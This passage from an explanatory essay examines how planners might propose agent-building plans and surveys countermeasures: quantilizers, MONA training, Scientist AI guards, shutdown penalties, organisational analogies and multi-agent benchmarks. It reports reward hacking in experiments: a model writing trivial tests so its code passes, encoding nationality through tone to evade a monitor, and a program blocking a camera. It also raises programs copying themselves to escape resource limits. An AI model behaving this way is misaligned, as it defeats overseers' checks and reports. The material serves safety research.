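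Review becomes less reliable if developers also train the planner on the verdicts, because the planner then produces more of any kind of plan that reviewers wrongly approve. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak check to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed making the planner search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a source of plans that people already trust, such as plans written by experienced research directors, and picks at random from the best fraction q of those plans. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01, a developer could collect 1,000 such plans, score them,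 and pick one at random from the best 10.

Let B(π) be the probability that the trusted source produces plan π. The quantilizer discards all but the best fraction q, and the plans it keeps divide the whole probability between them, so

probability that the quantilizer returns π ≤ B(π) / q.

The same holds for any kind of plan. If agent-building plans make up a share p of what the source produces, they make up at most p/q of what the quantilizer returns, however inaccurate their scores are. The table shows this limit for several values.

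| Share of agent-building plans in the trusted source | Limit with q = 0.1 | Limit with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | None |

The limits are worst cases, in which every agent-building plan scores high enough to stay in the draw. They also apply to each question separately, so at one in ten thousand per question, somebody who asks 1,000 questions has up to a 9.5% chance of getting at least one agent-building plan.

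The bottom row shows how the protection weakens when ordinary plans often launch agents. At a source share of 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might return an agent-building plan half the time, and one with q = 0.01 gives no protection. A source that people trusted because few could launch an agent becomes less safe as more people routinely rent them.

Developers could use only plans from before agents were available, but they would lose more recent knowledge. They could also run a checker over the source to remove plans that build agents. If 5% of the plans build agents and the checker removes 98% of those, about 0.1% of the remaining plans build agents, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer returns one at most about 1% of the time. An imperfect definition of an agent is much more useful here than in a ban, because the quantilizer can make the plans the checker misses at most 10 times as common.

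The limit applies to how often something happens, not how bad it is. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm from the quantilizer's plan is at most 1/q times the expected harm from a plan drawn directly from the source. For example, if one in a million of the trusted source's plans would kill a billion people, a plan drawn directly from the source causes 1,000 expected deaths. With q = 0.01, the limit for the quantilizer's plan is 100,000. So people have to trust even the source's rarest plans.

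The chance of success is limited in the same way. If one in a million of the source's plans would cure the disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a cure. It is therefore least useful for the hardest tasks, where an agent also has the greatest advantage. It does better when ordinary plans have a reasonable chance of success. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random plan from the best 1% scores on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the source's average.

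Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose the right fraction and the right source. The formula p/q helps choose the fraction once p is known, but if p is one in a million, measuring it means checking millions of plans.

### Training on approval instead of results

A quantilizer limits the search that takes place after someone asks a question. Farquhar and colleagues instead change how developers train the system in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Their method is *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of it:

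ordinary training: maximise r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

MONA: maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects, and the overseer must not base it on the action's actual consequences. Unlike an LCDT agent, a planner trained with MONA can still give useful long-term advice, because the overseer, not the planner, looks ahead.

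If a planner sometimes proposes the unsupervised research program, training it on results makes such proposals more common whenever the program finds a cure, even if nobody understands how. Under MONA, they become more common only if the overseer reads the plan and expects it to go well. An overseer who distrusts unsupervised programs gives the plan a low mark, and later successes don't change it.

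Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, none of which involves launching an agent. They were studying multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers didn't want.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The model was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for thorough tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

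In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training the model scored higher than that, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to base its decisions on that tone. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its results.

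The third was a gridworld in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would see the box and end the game. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from data that Google DeepMind released for this game. The ordinary program cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA program never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures depend on perfect approval, calculated from a program that already played correctly. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one, which is closer to what developers would have. His best run still had no cheating, but the program behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to too little training,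 since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. The result is early and comes from one small game.

The overseer must also avoid judging by results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the loan decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The cheating returned because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the other model. If an overseer rated agent-building plans by launching the agents in a realistic simulation, training would again favour whatever succeeded there.

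For agent-building plans, the most serious gap in MONA is that it does nothing about harm done in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step smaller than anything that could be unacceptably dangerous on its own. But launching a program is one short step with years of consequences, so the protection depends on the overseer's judgment of that step. A badly chosen overseer could make matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market, where traders bet on how well an action will turn out. Traders who expected the research program to succeed would bet on it, and the planner would learn to propose it even if the overseer had no idea what it would do.

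MONA also reduces performance. A system could hardly have learned AlphaGo's 37th move this way, because experts would have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems but present it as an option for much more capable ones. They prove that a system trained to choose the actions an expert could make best use of does at least as well as the expert, provided the training works perfectly. This is their reply to the complaint that MONA would only produce copies of human planners.

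### A predictor in place of a planner

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities and leave people to make the plans. One part produces theories that explain the available data. The other estimates how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true, weighting the theories by their plausibility. It might, for example, estimate how likely a tumour is to shrink if a patient takes a certain compound.

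Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They want a system that is intelligent but has less ability to affect the world and isn't goal-directed. Given a set of theories, every question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for the effects it would have. To avoid predictions that come true because people believe them, users can ask about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

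An honest predictor should give a truthful answer even when that answer is an agent. If a user asks how likely the disease is to disappear after someone launches the research program, and the true estimate is 90%, the system should report 90%. A user who asks the same question about 1,000 plans gets the score S(π) for each and can sort the plans by score. The predictor and the sorted list together make up the planner of the medical example. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that someone could turn the system into an agent, perhaps without meaning to, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

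The proposed safeguard for Scientist AI is a second copy of the system that estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withholds the answer if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and theories in which a plan does serious harm have 5% of the total weight. The estimate is then about 5%, so the safeguard withholds the plan. This works without a definition of an agent, though someone has to define harm. It should also help with unfamiliar plans. The system is meant to keep every theory that the evidence hasn't ruled out, so when there is little evidence about a new kind of agent, the theories in which it does harm should keep some weight.

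Bengio and colleagues require the guarding copy to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. This is easy when the guard watches another copy of itself, but a research program that improves for years could become harder to predict than anything the guard understood when it approved the plan. A strict threshold would also withhold many useful plans, and someone who wanted those plans could remove the guard. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures alone can't solve this, and they also call for laws and treaties.

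LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a more formal version from the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. LawZero's researchers train the system to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody made a claim, not as a fact. They also never reward an answer for what happens after people use it, a condition they call consequence invariance. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this, and it penalises the inaccuracy required. Under stated assumptions, LawZero concludes that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

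If the argument is right, it shows roughly what the medical example assumes, that the system has no aims of its own. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives the formal argument, handles tasks that need an agent by putting the agency into separate code that people can inspect and having the predictor decide which actions may go ahead. A plan to build an agent would therefore be acceptable if the agent had this design, so the proposal doesn't aim to keep all such plans from users.

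Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was, until recently, that the world wants agents and it isn't one. Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. For now, the guarantees depend on assumptions that LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

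### Putting limits into the objective

The person asking can also change the score. Drexler's bounded services have budgets and deadlines, and the same conditions can go into a request for a plan. It helps to separate a deadline for the cure from an end date for whatever the plan sets in motion. One possible score adds a term to the earlier one, which subtracted λ times the cost from the chance of success:

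S = P − λc − μR,

where P is now the probability of a cure by the deadline, R is the probability that something the plan started is still running after the end date, and μ (mu) says how much overrunning matters.

Two versions of the research program might cost the same. One has no end date, a 70% chance of success and R = 1. The other shuts down on 31 December, which lowers its chance to 66%, and has R = 0.01 because the shutdown might fail. The program with no end date ranks first if μ is zero, but the one that shuts down ranks first once μ is above about 0.04. For a harder disease, the chances might be 50% without an end date and 5% with one, and μ would have to be above about 0.45 for the program that shuts down to rank first. A penalty that works for easy goals may therefore be far too small for hard ones.

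A deadline alone can make agent-building plans more likely, because it favours fast plans and speed is one of an agent's main advantages. The script in the paperclip story kept the owner's deadline but changed "lots" of paperclips to "the most".

An end date for the planner wouldn't stop the agents it designed. R covers everything the plan starts, but someone has to decide what that includes. If the program emails a scientist, who writes a second program a year later, it isn't clear whether the second program counts.

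A limit on a shared resource, like the single bank account, doesn't depend on the answer. If all the computers are on a lease that ends on 31 December, whatever is running on them stops that day. The request can also include the lease, so that the planner ranks only plans that could work within it. A program that copied itself to other computers would escape the limit, and a planner that scored only the chance of a cure might rank a plan containing such a program first. The request therefore also has to penalise the use of any other computer, and a reviewer who can recognise instructions to copy a program elsewhere is still useful.

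## What happens when people found organisations to reach a goal

People gave open-ended goals to other reasoners long before computers existed. A donor who wants a disease cured rarely plans the experiments herself. She funds an institute and appoints a director to choose the work. The staff use their results to decide what to do next, much as the research program in the medical example would, so the donor has in effect chosen a plan that builds an agent. Most people wouldn't consider this reckless. Armstrong couldn't settle whether a firm counts as a subagent, but among things with a long history, organisations come closest to being one.

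### Why founders leave the details out

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if, as economists described it, prices guide what everyone produces. A donor could in principle buy each test, each batch of chemicals and each hour of a statistician's time on the market. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. A firm replaces most of those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow an employer's directions, within certain limits, in return for pay.

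The contract states only the limits. Coase thought this mattered most in long arrangements. The further ahead a buyer looks, the harder it is to specify what she will want done, so she buys a service in general terms and settles the details later. Ginsberg's counting proof reaches a similar conclusion from the number of possible situations rather than the difficulty of forecasting them.

The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms exist because the future is uncertain and people with better judgment end up directing the rest. Coase replied that such people can simply sell their advice, and that every business already buys a lot of it. By that reasoning, a planner's good judgment doesn't justify putting it, or anything it designs, in charge. The justification would have to be the cost of turning each piece of advice into an arrangement that somebody carries out. If advice is cheap to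 get and easy to act on, the donor can keep deciding for herself.

When a contract leaves something out, somebody still has to decide it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but a contract lasting decades can't list every impurity. Ten years later the mine may be free to deliver coal with a lot of ash, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and its owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, he could order the cleaner coal. Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded that owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover, which they called the *residual control right*.

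Research contracts have many such gaps. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on Hart's prize, gives the example of a researcher developing a new technology for a company. It may be impossible to specify the invention beforehand or to verify its quality afterwards. Paying by results then works badly, and who has the right to decide matters more.

So the donor should take care over who holds that right when she founds the institute. But Hart points out that the plant gains little from owning the mine if only the current manager can run it, because the manager can then demand a huge rise for obeying. Similarly, someone who owns every computer that a research program runs on can switch it off, but if only that program can do the work, they give up the cure by doing so.

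### The price of discretion

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what delegation costs. In their terms, a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves some authority to decide. (An "agent" here is just someone who acts for someone else.) If both look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. The resulting *agency costs* are

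agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss.

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and restrict the agent, through means such as budgets and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those best for her.

Suppose a donor gives an institute $10 million a year, and the staff, left alone, would waste $2 million of it on work that is worthless to her. Each reviewer she hires costs $100,000 and halves whatever loss remains. With these invented numbers, her costs are:

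| Reviewers | Monitoring | Residual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $125,000 | $525,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $62,500 | $562,500 |

The total cost is lowest with four reviewers. The fourth saves $125,000, but a fifth would save only $62,500, which is less than a reviewer costs. A donor who works this out will knowingly accept a loss of $125,000 a year. Bonding can lower the total. If the institute pays $50,000 for an independent audit that halves the loss before any reviewer is hired, three reviewers are enough and the total falls to $475,000.

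This calculation counts only the donor's losses, because Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss by what the principal loses. If the staff cheated their patients exactly as the donor wished, the residual loss would be zero. Agency theory studies agents who stray from the goal, whereas the argument about planners is mostly about agents that stick to it.

### The foundation that beat polio

The US National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, named after an old term for polio, is a good example of what can happen when an organisation reaches its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided because of polio, announced it in September 1937. In the announcement, which appears in *The Dawn Of The National Foundation For Infantile Paralysis* (The President's Birthday Magazine, 1938), he called for one national body to lead every phase of the fight against the disease, from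 laboratory research to the care of people already paralysed. He chose 34 trustees and took no post himself. He didn't say what the foundation should do if it succeeded.

The foundation started in January 1938 under Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's friend and former law partner. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how O'Connor built up 3,100 local chapters, which raised small gifts from tens of millions of people. The money paid for research, training and patient care. By 1954, according to PBS, the foundation was collecting nearly half of all donations to health charities, though several other diseases were bigger threats to public health.

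O'Connor was already worrying about success in 1951, when Jonas Salk, a researcher with a grant from the foundation, started work on a vaccine. That year O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors hearing that his car was about to become obsolete, and he invited Melvin Glasser, a former Red Cross colleague, to take charge of worrying about the future. They could not consult Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

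Early in 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Glasser commissioned research on whether the public would support a different cause. Gallup surveyed 2,000 people, and a Columbia University research bureau interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The findings suggested that the foundation could probably take on other diseases if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. O'Connor declared that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

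The same two research groups supported the sociologist David Sills's study of the foundation, *The Volunteers* (1957). According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review, Sills was mainly interested in the local branches and in how members help shape an organisation's character and future. His last chapter discusses what happens to an organisation that has already achieved its purpose. The book was published a year before O'Connor gave the foundation's answer to that question.

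Some 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the vaccine trial in 1954, and on 12 April 1955 the public learned that the vaccine was safe and effective. Glasser went back to looking for a new goal for the organisation, which had been designed in 1938 to suit polio. Its managers now chose diseases that suited the way it already worked. Glasser had drawn up 28 criteria, and an essential one was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the charity relied on small gifts. In November 1956 O'Connor and three colleagues went through the shortlist in the Bahamas. They turned down geriatrics partly because O'Connor thought it wouldn't interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little useful to do. They chose arthritis and birth defects, which disabled children as polio did and called for similar rehabilitation.

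O'Connor announced the new programme on 22 July 1958. It kept polio and added other viral diseases, arthritis, birth defects and disorders of the central nervous system. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, describes the programme in its own history as a mission to prevent birth defects, which was only one part of it. O'Connor wanted the foundation to be a "flexible force" that could take up new health problems as they arose.

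The public was less keen. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, and they fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. In 1960 O'Connor stopped paying polio patients' bills, which he had promised to go on doing, and more volunteers left than anyone had expected. The existing arthritis charity resented the competition. In 1963 its parent association opened talks about having a single national body for arthritis, and the next year O'Connor gave up his own arthritis programme in favour of a reorganised Arthritis Foundation. With polio under control as well, only birth defects were left. In 1965 contributions rose for the first time in a decade. (The foundation later took the name of its famous fundraising campaign. Baghdady and Maddock give the date as 1976 in their text and 1979 in their chart, and an older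 page from the March of Dimes also gives 1979.)

The foundation survived the decline of polio by taking up other goals, which doesn't fit Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence. An agent of the kind he describes would have preserved its original goal as well as itself, and would still have been working against polio in the 1960s.

Jensen and Meckling warn against treating organisations as people with motives of their own. They regard a firm or charity as a legal fiction within which many people with conflicting aims reach some kind of balance. O'Connor believed in what he had built, and people in the chapters wanted to keep doing something tangible for patients, so they had reasons to continue that didn't depend on polio.

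### A programme that closed

The smallpox eradication programme wound down after reaching its goal. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, stepped up the programme in 1967. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated. WHO kept a few related duties, such as overseeing the remaining laboratory stocks of the virus.

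Part of the explanation is probably who had the right to decide. In Hart's terms, the residual control rights over the smallpox programme lay with WHO and its member states, who had plenty of other diseases to fight and no need to find the programme a new purpose. At the polio foundation they lay with O'Connor and the trustees, whose organisation would have disappeared without one. WHO carried on, so the example shows only that a parent body can close one of its parts. That is easier than closing oneself, but it is the more useful model for someone launching a research programme, who could leave the decision to stop it with a hospital that has other work to do.

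### What holds organisations back

The comparison supports part of the argument about planners quite well. When a goal is open-ended and nobody knows how to reach it, people with money often set up something that can reason and give it discretion. They may also forget to plan for its end. But an organisation is made up of people, which restrains it in ways that might not apply to a program.

Staff have their own aims and consciences. An employee whose boss tells her to falsify a trial may refuse, resign or go to a newspaper. By Jensen and Meckling's definition her refusal is an agency cost, because the principal loses by it, but it protects everyone else. People also block plans for less noble reasons. The polio foundation and the arthritis charity first agreed to merge, but the charity's chapters refused to back their national officials and voted to stay separate. If a program launches a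 thousand copies of itself, the copies are likely to agree with one another, so they are less likely to block a plan.

Outsiders can intervene too. Jensen and Meckling stress that the law limits which contracts people may make, and that courts settle disputes over them. The law also limits the employer's authority. Coase notes that a contract with no limits on that authority would be voluntary slavery, and cites a legal scholar who thought such a contract void.

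Investors also limit what managers can do. Hart discusses managers who want to keep a failing company going because they enjoy running it, even if its assets would be worth much more elsewhere. In a study of start-ups, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that contracts often give the investor control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The investor doesn't have to prove that the manager has done anything wrong. Someone launching a research program could use a similar trigger, provided the program couldn't alter the figures or hold on to its computers.

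Organisations also get harder to run as they grow. Coase thought that the cost of organising one more transaction inside a firm eventually rises to the cost of buying the same thing on the market, and that the firm then stops growing. That point depends on technology. He expected the telephone to make firms larger, unless it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising. Copying a program takes minutes and needs no recruitment, so an organisation made of programs might grow much further before reaching that limit. But the copies would still have to coordinate, and in the paperclip story they duplicated a lot of each other's work.

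Monitoring is worth less when work moves too fast to follow. The institute's reviewers could each halve the remaining loss only because they could follow the staff's work. If the work moved so fast that each reviewer caught only 4% of the loss, the first would save $80,000 but cost $100,000. A donor who cared only about the total would then hire no reviewers and accept the whole $2 million loss. The polio foundation's managers, by contrast, took about five years to plan their change of goal and then announced it at a press conference.

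### Whether delegation would be tolerable without the brakes

Some people will find this reassuring. People set up companies, charities and public bodies all the time, and few founders can supervise them closely. The usual results are waste and some drift from the original purpose, and the drift can do good. By late 1964, for example, the former polio foundation was supporting 51 centres for patients with birth defects. On this view, an agent built to cure a disease would probably go wrong in similarly ordinary ways, and people would cope.

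The less comfortable view is that delegating to an organisation stays tolerable because outside limits restrain it. The foundation depended on donations, and when they fell, O'Connor had to end a policy he had promised to continue. An organisation that earned its own income would not have faced that pressure. But the main fault of the programme he announced in 1958 was its vagueness, and nothing in the case suggests that the foundation would have become dangerous if donations had not fallen.

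An organisation with weak restraints makes a better test. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading venture. It had a monopoly and an army, and its directors in London waited months for news from India. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of the subcontinent, and the British government did not take over until 1858. All its staff were human, with human consciences. Few companies have gone that far, but probably few have had an army, a monopoly and such distant supervisors at the same time.

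## When today's AI systems hand work to subagents and scripts

Many AI agents now hand parts of their work to other agents, so researchers can give the same task to an agent that delegates and to one that doesn't. Nobody can make that comparison for the campaign against polio, which can't be run again without a foundation. The results of such tests bear on a disputed step in the argument about planners, the claim that for some goals a plan that launches an agent works better than any plan that doesn't. If the claim is true, delegating should raise scores on some tasks, and systems trained for high scores should learn to delegate.

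### How an agent calls a subagent

Most AI agents are language models running in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to read a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The model can launch a subagent with the same kind of request. The agent that splits up the task and assigns the parts to subagents is called the *orchestrator*.

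Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers to see how this works. In the version he examined, in June 2025, a call went like this:

1. The orchestrator writes a description of the job and passes it to the launching tool.
2. The software starts a separate agent with an empty memory. It sees the description but not the conversation that led to it.
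3. The subagent works in its own loop with fewer tools. It could search and read files but couldn't change them or run commands.
4. It sends back one message and stops. The orchestrator can't ask it a follow-up question.
5. The orchestrator reads the message, which its instructions say it should generally trust, and carries on.

Subagents are useful largely because they start with an empty memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, which developers measure in tokens (pieces of text often a few letters long). In October 2025 Willison asked Claude Code to document the page templates of a software project using subagents. It launched five at once, and each finished in under two minutes, whereas running them one after another would have taken more than eight. Together they used about 422,000 tokens, more than the 200,000 that a single context could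 hold, but the orchestrator had to read only their five reports.

### Who decides to launch one

Claude Code comes with some ready-made subagents. One, called Explore, gathers information about a codebase, and since October 2025 it has run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator. When an orchestrator calls Explore, it is using a subagent that people designed for that purpose.

In other systems the orchestrator designs the subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that gives each new subagent a role, a language model, a set of tools and a description of its part of the task. In an example from *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a user asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 for the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 subject areas. The model created a subagent for each area and put their findings in a spreadsheet.

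A model can also write a script that launches subagents. In *When agents build agents*, David Sanchez describes a feature of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, in which the developer supplies the subagents and the orchestrator writes a program to run them. The program can start ten checks at once, take a vote on the results and repeat the checks that failed, and it returns only its final value to the orchestrator. The program looks a lot like the paperclip script, but it runs in a restricted version of the Python programming language and can call only the subagents on the developer's list.

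*AutoAgent* (Tang, Fan and Huang, 2026) goes further and has a model write the agents. In the paper's example, a user asks for a comparison of Apple and Microsoft shares. The system writes the code for a "Financial Agent", runs it and returns the analysis. This is a small-scale plan that includes building an agent, but it isn't evidence that strong optimisation leads to agents, because AutoAgent is designed to build them.

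Much of the evidence has the same problem. If a system launches subagents because a user or developer told it to, that doesn't show that launching them was the best way to do the task. Showing that requires comparing scores with and without subagents, or seeing whether a model launches them when it has a choice.

### Anthropic's research system and its token bill

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web. A lead agent writes a plan, launches several subagents to look into different parts of the question, reads what they find and decides whether to launch more. Anthropic says it uses agents because nobody can predict the steps of a research project, so a fixed sequence won't work, which is much the same point Ginsberg made about robots.

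On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

The team also did far more work. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90% figure therefore reflects both delegation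 and the extra tokens.

The lead agent also delegated when it didn't help. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions. When subagents were told only to research a shortage of computer chips, one studied the car industry's troubles in 2021 while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic had to add guidelines to the prompt, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison. The prompt also encouraged delegation. Willison quotes a passage that tells the lead agent it *must* create several subagents at the start, typically three, unless the question is straightforward. So the number of subagents reflects Anthropic's experience as much as any choice by the model.

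### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of delegation from the effect of effort. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than a single agent. They tested four kinds of team: agents that worked separately while a program joined up their answers, agents directed by an orchestrator, agents that debated among themselves, and agents that had both an orchestrator and debate. The experiments covered 260 combinations, with up to nine models and six sets of tasks.

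The table gives the average share of tasks that a single agent completed and the result for the best and worst kind of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | 0.347 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 0.629 | 0.664 | +5.6% | −11% |
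| Command-line jobs | 0.344 | 0.350 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 0.522 | 0.511 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks tested, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though both jobs were trivial, and used up its budget on messages.

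The best arrangement was a team for four of the six sets of tasks. Two of the four gains over a single agent are modest, though, and the one for command-line jobs amounts to about one extra success in 160 attempts. Kim and colleagues also found that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, even with the same number of rounds.

In the earlier scoring rule, S = p − λc, suppose c measures token use and equals 1 for a single agent. A team with an orchestrator uses about 3.85 times as many tokens, so on the financial tasks its p rises by 0.282 and its penalty rises by 2.85λ. It ranks first if λ is below about 0.10. For finding information on the web, the best team used about 3.63 times as many tokens and raised p by 0.029, so λ would have to be below about 0.011. A planner that ignores token use would recommend the team in both cases, while one with λ between about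 0.011 and 0.10 would recommend it only for finance.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This roughly fits the argument about planners, which implies that agents have the greatest advantage where ordinary methods usually fail. But single agents succeeded less than 45% of the time on both the command-line jobs and the web searches, and teams barely helped with either. The 45% figure is a rule of thumb, since their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Whether a job splits into independent parts seems to matter more.

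In all these tasks, the agent works without a user, as *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out. The paper describes a test, with a plan published in advance, in which the agents have to deal with a user. Each system does the same 50 tasks three times, and the team may write no more tokens than the single agent did. The paper also warns that the outcome of any such comparison depends on what the researchers choose to hold equal, because most of the cost lies in the text that models read.

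SwarmBench tests orchestrators that design their own subagents. Gao and colleagues gave ten models 400 problems of eight types and did not let the orchestrator use tools or answer anything itself. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 points, while the cheaper models available as subagents averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 working alone. The study did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so part of the gap may come from GPT-5.4 being a better model.

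Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both as an orchestrator and alone, which makes for a fairer comparison. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. It did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight task types, but worse at downloading batches of files and diagnosing system failures. Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The orchestrators were generally better at handing out work than at combining the results.

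### A model that writes code to call itself

In these comparisons, researchers mostly decided in advance how the team was organized. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide a problem, and their design links delegation to performance quite directly.

Models do badly with very long texts and can't take in a text longer than their context window. Zhang and colleagues store the text as a variable in a running Python session and tell the model only its length, its opening and how to access it. The model then writes code to search the text or split it up, sees a short extract of whatever the code prints, and writes more code. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text and store the reply. When the code sets a variable named "Final", the session ends and that variable's value becomes the answer.

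Because the calls sit inside a program, a few lines of code can launch many of them. One of the tests asks about pairs of entries in a long list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, too many for a model to request one at a time in words, but a loop of three or four lines can go through them all.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with different limits on how many levels of calls its code could make. With one level, the code could call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which answered directly. With more levels, the model it called could also write code and make its own calls. The scores are out of 100.

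| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code, no calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Totals over a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about pairs in a long list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

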